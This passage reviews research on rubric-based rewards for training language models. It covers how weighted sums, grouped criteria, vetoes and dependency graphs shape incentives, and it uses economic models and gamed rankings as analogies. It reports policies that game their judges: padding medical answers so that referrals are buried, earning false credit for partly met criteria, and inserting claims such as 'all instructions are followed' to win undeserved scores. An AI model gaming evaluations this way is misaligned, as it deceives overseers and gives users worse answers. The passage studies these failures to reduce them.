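Training on the weighted sum raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The trained model's reply to the message "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not get lost in verbose text. In another case, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters.

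The paper explains this by how hard each point is to earn. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about emergency care. The policy can already produce the reminder, so its answers fill up with easy material.

The size of the measured loss depends partly on the evaluator. Appropriateness scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, gave much lower scores, but they showed a similar collapse, from 33.7 to 14.4. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. On HealthBench's own test of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but it did worst on criteria about the complexity of responses. These results are convincing about the direction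 of the change but less so about its exact size.

### Grouping criteria so that they must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, divides a prompt's criteria into two to five groups. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a penalty means avoiding the fault. A group $I_k$ earns its whole weight if every criterion in it holds, and nothing otherwise:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

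In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. A language model sorted 32 criteria into four groups: emergency care (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and communication (20). It then rewrote each group as a short description ending in a failure condition, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent. A response that meets the failure condition earns nothing for that group.

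The bicarbonate rubric could also have four groups: the dose and the reason for it (9 points), the formula and the steps (8), the patient's values and the severity (5), and the risks (1). Answer A then keeps its 18 points and C its 10. Answer B drops from 11 to 6, because it applies the formula without the required steps, and D drops to 0. B's advantage falls from +0.13 to −0.38 and C's rises from −0.04 to +0.23, even without a gate on the dose.

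The expected reward shows how grouping changes the incentives. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer complies with criterion $i$, and $W$ the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is $\sum_i |w_i|\,p_i / W$, and its derivative with respect to $p_i$ is always $|w_i|/W$. If compliance with each criterion is independent, the probability that a whole group holds is the product of its $p_i$, so for a criterion in group $k$

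$$\frac{\partial\, E[\tilde{R}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \ne i} p_j$$

Suppose a 10-point rubric has a group of three one-point criteria: essential emergency advice, which the policy gives in 10% of its answers, and two easy reminders, each of which it gives in 90%. Under a sum, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the probability of meeting each criterion is 0.1. Under grouping, it is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 for the emergency advice and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 for each reminder, so the derivative for the emergency advice is nine times as large.

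But this holds only if the other criteria in the group are easy. If two of the three criteria had a probability of 10%, the derivatives would be 0.027 for each hard criterion and 0.003 for the easy one, all well below those for a sum. Real verdicts also aren't independent, so the formula shows the direction of the incentive better than its size.

### What the controls establish

The paper trained other versions of Qwen3-4B to find out what caused the collapse. These are averages over three runs, except for the untrained model:

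| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
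| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and using a single overall score recovered 10.7. Shortening answers by 42% recovered only about one point, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The larger model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 before training to 29.5 after training on the sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score.

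All-or-nothing groups don't seem necessary, since partial credit and an overall score did about as well. In all the successful versions, the judge considers several criteria together and no criterion earns a fixed amount by itself. The gradient derived above explains why grouping helps, but it can't explain why the overall score does, because that score has no products in it.

The test of new weights changed them only moderately. It tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, removed the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless medical tests. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of all criteria. If the original weights had all been equal, the new ones would have given critical criteria about 38% of the points in total, and a single critical criterion in a rubric of 30 about 9%, so easy criteria could still make up for missing it. Moderate reweighting didn't help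 in this test, but much larger weights might.

Another control complicates the paper's claim that aggregation is the main cause. Adding one criterion to every rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the plain sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The paper doesn't count this criterion as part of its method because it had a large weight, between a sixth and a third of the total, and covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Still, the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation for a similar reversal, that rubrics leave out important faults. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, so aggregation and missing criteria both seem to be real problems.

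### Where grouping stops helping

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. The paper attributes the remaining loss to compensation between groups, because ProRubric still adds the group scores together. But the version with a single group, where no such compensation is possible, scored no better. Something else must cause much of the loss, most likely that the judge keeps rewarding added material the user doesn't need.

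The single group also had a weaker learning signal. In 63% to 66% of its sampled groups, all eight answers got the same reward. A low pass rate is enough to cause this. If every answer had a 5% chance of passing, 66% of groups (0.95⁸) would contain no passing answer. The weaker signal may be why the single group's coverage was lower than ProRubric's.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model preserved appropriateness. With the strongest penalty tested, the weighted sum scored 49.3 on appropriateness, but its coverage rose only to 28.4. ProRubric with a milder penalty had higher coverage, at 30.5, and scored 48.0 on appropriateness. Training directly on ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score, matched ProRubric's coverage and scored 66.3 on appropriateness without reinforcement learning. However, it worsened other results, including a drop of 5.7 points on a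 medical exam, where ProRubric's score hardly changed.

The paper also trained models in three other domains and scored 200 prompts in each of the four with the same general criteria for focus and fit:

| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while three partial changes each recovered at most 3.2: grouping the original criteria, giving one overall score, and rewriting each criterion while keeping the sum. A policy can't satisfy the science criteria by naming a topic, because they require work such as deriving a threshold energy. But the science rubrics also had only about 7.5 criteria each, while the others had 27 to 32, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

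The paper has no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. Users also sometimes want breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the scientific literature, the weighted sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1.

### Why did vetoes and minimums do worse elsewhere?

Huang and colleagues also tested two rules that limit compensation, and both lost to a plain weighted sum. Their veto makes the reward depend on a set of hard rules, and their minimum puts the emphasis on the criterion with the lowest score. These are averages over the same six benchmarks as before, in percent:

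| Model | Before training | Veto | Minimum | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.82 | 40.19 | 40.59 | 43.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.98 | 53.70 | 53.96 | 58.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.42 | 61.38 | 61.30 | 65.47 |

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Two general chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, accounted for roughly two thirds to five sixths of the shortfall. On HealthBench, the veto scored 0.9 to 2.8 points below the sum, and the minimum scored 0.1 to 1.1 points below it. None of the six benchmarks checks appropriateness against held-out physician criteria, so either rule could have improved appropriateness without this appearing in the averages. But different measures can't fully explain the conflict, because ProRubric also beat the sum on Arena-Hard and HealthBench.

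The drift penalty doesn't explain it either. Huang and colleagues used one with a coefficient of 0.001, while the main ProRubric runs had none. The ProRubric study also tried the weighted sum with a penalty five times as strong, and appropriateness stayed at 25.8.

A more likely reason is that the rules discard different amounts of information. Under a strict minimum, an answer with one score of 3 and nine scores of 9 ties with an answer that gets 3 on everything. The minimum is also sensitive to judge errors. If a judge independently fails each satisfied yes-or-no criterion 5% of the time, it will fail a perfect answer on at least one of ten criteria 40% of the time. In ProRubric, the judge gives one verdict per group and the reward adds up several groups, so a single mistake removes only part of the reward.

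The rubrics also differed. Huang and colleagues scored most qualities from 0 to 10 and reserved yes-or-no verdicts for hard rules. A policy can't get full marks on a graded criterion by merely mentioning a topic, so there may have been fewer easy points to offset a missed essential criterion, and less for a veto to prevent.

Vetoes may work better when they cover only a few specific faults. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria aimed at known ways of gaming the reward and multiplies the ordinary score by the verdicts on them, so breaking any one reduces the reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives partial credit for good features but removes all of it if the judge confirms a listed pitfall. Under both rules, meeting one ordinary criterion can still make up for missing another, but a response loses all its credit if the judge wrongly finds a vetoed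 fault.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

A veto cancels the whole reward, even though a failure often undermines only some of the other criteria. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink if the facts are wrong. Similarly, an answer should lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer only if it gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues call it "false credit propagation" when points or penalties count even though their condition isn't met.

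Their method, GEAR, draws a graph for each prompt, with arrows from conditions to the criteria that depend on them. The judge gives each criterion a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, read as the probability that it holds. GEAR then works through the graph from the conditions onwards and turns each $p_i$ into an adjusted score $a_i$:

$$a_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl[\,1 - (1-\lambda_{ji})(1-a_j)\,\bigr]$$

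The product runs over the conditions for criterion $i$, and $a_j$ is the adjusted score of condition $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the fraction of criterion $i$'s score that remains if condition $j$ fails. $\lambda_{ji}$ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without the condition. The reward is the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

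Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence but 0.1 for getting the facts right. If correct facts are a strong prerequisite, the evidence score becomes 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.25. If they are a weak prerequisite, it becomes 0.58. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 gives the plain sum, and setting them all to 0 with yes-or-no verdicts gives a hard gate.

Lv and colleagues compared the three rules on medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three training runs for each. The hard gate used the same graph as GEAR:

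| Model | Plain sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

This comparison is the best available evidence on the conflict between the other two studies, because only the strictness changed while the criteria and dependencies stayed the same. A hard gate did worse than no gate, as Huang and colleagues also found, while a softer gate did better. The content of the graph also mattered. On the medical benchmark, a graph with randomly rewired arrows scored 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7, while the real graph scored 62.9.

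GEAR is still fairly severe. When the judge found that both a criterion and its condition held, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's score on average, compared with 19% for the hard gate. On 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% and the hard gate 23%. People also preferred GEAR's answers to the plain sum's in 72.9% of decided pairs. None of these tests used held-out criteria like those in the ProRubric study, so it is unclear whether GEAR prevents a policy from burying the essential advice.

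The method also needs a correct graph. Two annotators checked 180 arrows and found 91.7% valid, but nobody measured how many arrows were missing. A simpler option is to write the condition into the criterion, for example "cites evidence for a correct dose" instead of "cites evidence", and keep the plain sum. This raised the average score across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3.

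## Can any choice of weights reward real quality rather than gaming?

The groups, vetoes and softer gates in the last section change how verdicts turn into a reward. Trying out rules one at a time can't show whether an untried set of weights would have done as well, or whether any rule could have. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) proves a theorem that covers both questions, although it was written with exams and credit scores in mind. It shows that whether an evaluator can reward honest work depends on how much that work raises the visible scores compared with the available shortcuts.

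In their model, a person divides a limited budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, such as a test score. The evaluator sees the features but not the actions, and turns the features into one score. If $x_j$ is the effort spent on action $j$, and $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much a unit of it contributes to feature $i$, then

$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big)$$

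The function $f_i$ is always increasing but may have diminishing returns. The person chooses the division of effort that gives the highest score.

### A student who can study, cheat or copy

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example is a class with a test and homework. Each unit of studying adds 2 points to both scores. Cheating adds 3 points to the test only, and copying adds 3 points to the homework only. Studying is therefore never the quickest way to raise either score. The table shows what one unit of effort earns under different weights, assuming that scores rise in a straight line:

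| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating | Copying | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Copying |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Studying |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | Studying |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Cheating |

With a test weight of $w$, cheating earns $3w$ and copying earns $3(1-w)$. Studying beats both when $w$ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, because each hour of it counts towards both scores.

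If studying adds only 1 point to each score, no weights make it the best strategy. Studying then earns 1 under any weights, while the better of the two shortcuts earns at least 1.5. Changing the formula that combines the scores doesn't help either. A student who spends half the time cheating and half copying gets 1.5 on both, so any rule that gives more reward for higher scores will favour that student over one who studies.

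The general test is whether shortcuts can replace honest work with less total effort. At the original rates, matching one unit of studying takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of copying, or 4/3 units in all, which is more effort than studying. At the lower rate, the replacement takes only 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of a unit. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if a replacement requiring less effort exists, no monotone rule can induce the honest work. A monotone rule never lowers the score when the features rise, and always offers some way to gain by raising one. Otherwise, if no such replacement exists, some weighted sum can induce the honest work, so a weighted sum works whenever any monotone rule does.

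This supports using weighted sums and suggests how to choose criteria. A rubric should include criteria that genuine work satisfies together but shortcuts satisfy only one at a time. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a restaurant can buy fake reviews to raise its ratings or pay people to check in to raise its visitor numbers, but better food raises both. The five referral criteria in the warfarin rubric lacked this property, because one stock sentence could satisfy all of them.

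But the theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how much each action adds to each feature. A rubric's author has at best a rough idea of this, and the rates change as the policy learns. The theorem also assumes a fixed budget. The closest thing a language model has to a budget is the length of its answer, and in the medical experiments answers grew to almost four times their original length. An answer that long can include both the shortcuts and the honest work.

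### Yes-or-no verdicts

The theorem also requires every feature to rise whenever effort does. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't meet this requirement, because it stays at 0 until the answer is good enough, then jumps to 1. Suppose a judge grades the test and the homework separately, passing each at a threshold of $t$ points, and the student has one unit of effort at the original rates.

| Threshold | Best possible result | What the effort has to include |
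|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Passes both | No studying at all |
| 1.8 | Passes both | At least 60% studying |
| 2.0 | Passes both | 100% studying |
| 2.5 | Passes one | At least 50% cheating, or 50% copying |

When the threshold $t$ is between 1.5 and 2, passing both takes a studying share of at least $2t - 3$. This holds for any positive weights, so the amount of studying required now depends on the judge's strictness rather than on the weights. Above 2, the weights only determine which of the two scores the student inflates. Changing the formula can't compensate for a lenient judge, because at a threshold of 1.5 the student who studies and the student who cheats and copies get identical verdicts.

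In other cases, a different formula does help. Sampled answers vary, so each way of answering has some probability of meeting each criterion. Suppose a hard dosing question has two criteria, a dose in the accepted range and a correct explanation. A genuine attempt meets both 45% of the time and otherwise meets neither. Quoting a standard dose always meets only the first criterion, and writing a textbook paragraph always meets only the second.

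Under a weighted sum, the genuine attempt scores 0.45 on average, while the better shortcut scores at least 0.5 whatever the weights. If both criteria must hold, the genuine attempt still averages 0.45 and each shortcut scores zero. The theorem doesn't cover this difference because it represents each feature by a single level. By that measure the shortcuts look better, since a policy that alternates between them meets each criterion half the time. But that policy never meets both criteria in the same answer, and a weighted sum gives no extra reward for meeting them together.

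This may be one reason grouping criteria helped in the medical experiments. The advantage disappears if the policy can fit both the standard dose and the textbook paragraph in one answer.

### One rule for many prompts

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers one person, or many people with the same abilities. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) shows that it fails when one rule has to serve people with different abilities. The paper's example has two types of student. For the first type, studying adds 4 points to the test and $p$ points to the homework, and cheating adds 9 points to the homework only. For the second type, the effects on the test and the homework are swapped.

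If $p$ is 6, equal weights work for both types, since studying adds 10 points in total and cheating adds 9. If $p$ is 4, the first type will study only if the test has at least 5/9 of the weight, and the second type only if the homework does. No weights can satisfy both conditions, but grading on the lower of the two scores works, because cheating takes time away from the score it doesn't raise. Solving the same inequalities for other values of $p$ shows that a weighted sum works when $p$ is at least 5, the minimum works when $p$ is at least 4, and no monotone rule works below 4.

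Alon and colleagues also construct a more extreme case, with any number of student types. In this case, a weighted sum can get at most one type to do only honest work, while a non-linear rule can get every type to do so.

A rubric reward faces this problem when the same weights apply to many prompts, as with Gunjal and colleagues' four importance labels. A model might take a shortcut on a dosing question by listing warnings, and on a question about symptoms by giving a confident diagnosis. Weights that discourage one shortcut could encourage the other. Choosing weights separately for each prompt would remove the conflict, but someone would have to know the shortcuts for each of 20,000 prompts. Alon and colleagues' examples prove only that such conflicts are possible. Nobody has measured how common they are in rubric training.

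Later work has found other uses for non-linear rules. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) adds up scores for separate tasks but keeps the total between a floor and a ceiling, and its proof shows that the best response is to work on every task the evaluator intended. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies yes-or-no decisions such as loans. Applying the true standard for creditworthiness works well if the easiest way to meet it is to become more creditworthy. If gaming is easier, the lender can raise the cutoff by as much as gaming could add. This stops bad loans but may miss the chance to encourage improvement. In one of the paper's examples, a non-linear boundary leads two unqualified applicants to become qualified and classifies all three applicants correctly.

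Ahmadi and colleagues also describe a result by Harris and others about repeated evaluation. If real improvement carries over to the next round and gaming has to start afresh each time, the evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Rubric training doesn't offer this advantage, because an update that trains the policy to add a stock disclaimer lasts as well as one that trains it to give the right dose.

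### Paying only for what can be measured

In the cases so far, honest work has always raised the visible scores at least a little. Economists have studied the harder case, in which some important work does not affect the scores. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

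Suppose basic skills are measurable and higher-order thinking is not. The school pays a salary plus a commission on test results. If the test has no random error, the best commission is

$$\alpha = B_1 - s\,B_2$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively, and $s$ is how much effort on thinking skills is lost for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If $B_1$ is 10 and $B_2$ is 15, the commission should be 4 when $s$ is 0.4 and zero when $s$ is 2/3. When $s$ is 1, it should be −5, so the school should penalise high test results rather than reward them. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, $s$ is negative and the commission should be above 10. The right weight for a measured criterion therefore depends on how rewarding it changes the effort spent on unmeasured ones.

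In another example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract of this kind is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do some good work without a bonus.

A language model also does some good work before any rubric training. Giving every answer the same reward is like paying a fixed fee, and it leaves the policy unchanged. This can be the better choice, since no version trained by reinforcement learning in the medical experiments matched the original model on appropriateness. The penalty for drifting from the original model acts like a smaller commission.

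Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training and reach a stronger conclusion. They assume that an answer has more qualities than the evaluation covers, and that the model has limited resources to divide among them. They prove that the uncovered qualities then get too little effort, or at best the right amount. They call reward hacking a structural feature of training that no patch can remove. They also expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools, because the number of pairs of tools that can interact rises from 45 with ten tools to 190 with twenty.

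Wang and Huang's proof assumes that each unit of effort improves exactly one quality, so effort put into a covered quality can't improve the others. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, however, studying raises two scores at once. If working out a dose carefully also makes the advice safer in ways the rubric doesn't check, rewarding a correct dose can improve that safety too. Likewise, a single criterion for a correct final result can cover many interactions between tools. Under-investment is therefore a serious risk in rubric training, but the proof doesn't show that it is inevitable.

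Changing the weights cannot penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't check for. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a generated rubric that checks only whether an answer gives the right capital, so an answer that names the right capital but makes another factual error earns full reward under any weighting.

### Two gamed indices

Doing Business was a World Bank index of how easy governments make it to run a company. The bank ended it in 2021 after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which the firm describes in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

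China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and the draft of the 2018 edition put it at 85th. Its score had risen, but countries near it in the ranking had improved more. The bank was in the middle of a campaign to raise capital, and its staff looked for ways to lift China's position. Adding data from Hong Kong would have put China at 70th. Using only the better of Beijing and Shanghai would also have helped China, but it would have helped other countries too. Staff instead changed three data points, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. This added nearly a point to China's score and brought it back to 78th.

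For the 2020 edition, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data to move it ahead of Jordan on the list of countries that had improved most. They also left out reforms by Azerbaijan that their checks had largely confirmed, which lowered its score by nearly two points. Machen and colleagues blame pressure from senior people at the bank, and say their findings don't imply misconduct by any government. Devex's *The World Bank’s Doing Business scandal* quotes a statement in which one of those senior people, the former chief executive Kristalina Georgieva, rejected the findings about her own role.

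In the second case, the figures came from the institution being ranked. Columbia University rose from 18th place in the U.S. News ranking in 1988 to 2nd in the 2022 edition. A mathematics professor there compared the figures behind that result with other data, most of it from Columbia itself. Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, reports these differences among others:

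| Measure | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | Part of 8% | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Full-time faculty with the top degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% |
| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per member of faculty | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 |

Columbia also claimed to spend $3.1 billion a year on teaching. According to Thaddeus, this included much of the $1.2 billion that its medical centre spent on patient care. The category mattered because the ranking scaled research spending by the share of students who were undergraduates. That share was about a third at Columbia, so a dollar of research counted about a third as much as a dollar of teaching.

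The graduation figures were accurate but left out transfer students, as the ranking's rules required. Transfer students made up over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates, and 85% of them graduated within six years, compared with 96% of the others. Including them would have lowered the overall rate to 92% and moved Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure. Three graduation rates made up 22.6% of the total weight, so the university had a strong reason to support the students included in them. Columbia gave transfer students less generous financial aid, though Thaddeus doesn't show that the ranking was the cause.

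Columbia later admitted to providing faulty data and fell to 18th, according to The Hill's *The scandal facing college ranking lists, explained*. Its teaching is very unlikely to have got that much worse between editions.

### Which of these can happen in training?

The two cases mix three ways of raising a score, and each calls for a different remedy.

| How the score rises | In the two indices | In rubric training |
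|---|---|---|
| The thing measured improves | A government makes it quicker to start a company | The policy gets more doses right |
| Effort moves to what counts | A university favours students in the graduation figures | The policy adds easy points and neglects what the rubric omits |
| The data are false | Staff alter China's figures; Columbia overstates its small classes | The policy makes false claims that the judge accepts |

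Evaluators want real improvement on what they measure, and this has an obvious counterpart in training. But such improvement can still draw effort away from things they don't measure. After the 2018 edition of Doing Business, the World Bank worked with China on advisory projects aimed at the country's results in the index. If these projects made it easier to start a company, the country gained something real. If they also took officials away from more useful reforms that the index didn't cover, part of that gain was offset by a loss the index didn't measure. Machen and colleagues don't say which happened.

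Moving effort to what counts has the closest counterpart in training, and the models of Kleinberg and Raghavan and of Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it. Weights can help move effort this way if honest work raises the scores enough to compete with the shortcuts.

Rubric-based rewards have only a partial counterpart to false data. A policy normally can't change a verdict after the judge has given it, the way World Bank staff changed China's figures. If a developer adjusts a rubric or swaps the judge to get a better result, that is a fault in the evaluation rather than gaming by the policy. But the policy writes the text that the judge reads, so it can make claims the judge can't check, much as Columbia reported its own class sizes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang,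 Du and colleagues, 2026) reports training models that invented details about things that don't exist when the reward model favoured confident, specific claims.

Changing the weights does little about false claims, because a false claim takes no more effort than a true one. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, it is a shortcut that raises the score with almost no effort, so honest work can rarely compete with it. Columbia's figures fit this. The four measures in the table together carried at most 13% of the ranking's weight, and two carried only 1% each, yet all four were wrong in the university's favour. Lowering a measure's weight reduces the benefit of falsifying it, but there is no penalty unless someone checks the figure.

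## What do models do when they game a rubric?

In rubric training, the judge is usually the only check on what the policy writes, but Mahmoud and colleagues added a second. A single judge gave the training reward, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same criteria, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judging. The panel also compared the trained and original models' answers without seeing the rubric. If the panel rates the trained model higher with the rubric but the original model higher without it, the rubric itself favours worse answers, and a better judge won't help.

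A policy can fool the judge into giving it credit for criteria its answers don't meet. It can also exploit the rubric by meeting the criteria with answers that are worse overall. *CARE* further divides rubric faults into criteria with loopholes and faults that no criterion covers.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts and on science prompts, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each domain. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge matched the panel's majority on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge matched it on 92% in both, but it costs much more to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

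### How much of the new credit is false?

Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion of 300 test prompts. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not 25 updates earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 50 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40%. Criteria that only two panel members reject don't count as rejected, so the estimate is cautious.

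| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

At the start, 39% of the weak judge's yeses were false, even though it agrees with the panel 83% of the time, because there were few true yeses to outnumber the false ones. False yeses made up 10.3% of its medical verdicts, and the untrained policy earned only about 29% of the available points. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about 30% of the weak judge's yeses were false before training. The same calculation gives about 16% for the strong judge, close to its actual rate throughout. The strong judge's rate therefore looks like ordinary error, while the weak judge's rose to about twice its ordinary level.

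Some of the climb in the exploitation rate could happen without the policy learning any tricks, because once it has learned to meet the criteria it can, a larger share of any new credit will be given in error. But real quality also stopped improving. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 after 250 updates and then slipped to 0.360 after 450, while the weak judge's own score rose almost to the end. The HealthBench score in that run peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%, but their table gives 19%). With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate climbed in much the same way for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

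The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that counts passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure the strong judge is as good as the panel, so some of the credit it gave that the panel called false may be the panel's mistake. The weak judge scored about four to six points lower, yet training against it went badly.

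### How answers get credit they haven't earned

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three main types. The examples here are invented:

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting part of a compound criterion is enough | 36.0% | Tells the user to call an ambulance and not to drive | Says to call an ambulance, with nothing about driving |
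| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | Says to ask the clinic before combining them |
| The right topic counts as the right claim | 29.4% | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Says that doctors give bicarbonate in stages |

In nearly a third of all cases, the judge accepted a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, even though its instructions were to say yes only if every part held. The instructions allowed an exception for criteria with wording such as "for example" or "including", where a single example is enough. A rubric writer who adds "including" to a criterion therefore makes it easier to meet, perhaps without intending to.

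These errors matter for the grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which limit compensation only if the judge enforces every part of a group. Grouping probably needs a better judge than a plain list does.

The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the different kinds of error appeared in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics. They may be right, but a single model wrote the explanation for every case, and it was told to give a structural reason and not to mention the content. This setup could make different mistakes look alike.

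### Answers that praise themselves

Some policies fool the judge more blatantly. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it undeserved credit. They trained a better judge on human verdicts and added two criteria to every rubric. One requires an answer free of artefacts such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

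He and colleagues report that these measures fully solved the problem in their experiments, although they support this with examples rather than counts. Their reward also required every criterion to hold, so one self-congratulating remark could reduce it to zero. If the same rule were added to a weighted sum of 30 equal criteria, breaking it would lower the reward by only about 3%, and a remark that won false credit on two other criteria would still raise the total.

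In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a baseline model to imitate a larger model's answers, then trained it on rubric rewards. The larger model had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score. After 600 updates on science prompts, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric.

One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution from statistical physics. The policy wrote that its response contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. That response got full marks, while one with actual formulas, from a model trained with the paper's own method, got 0.648.

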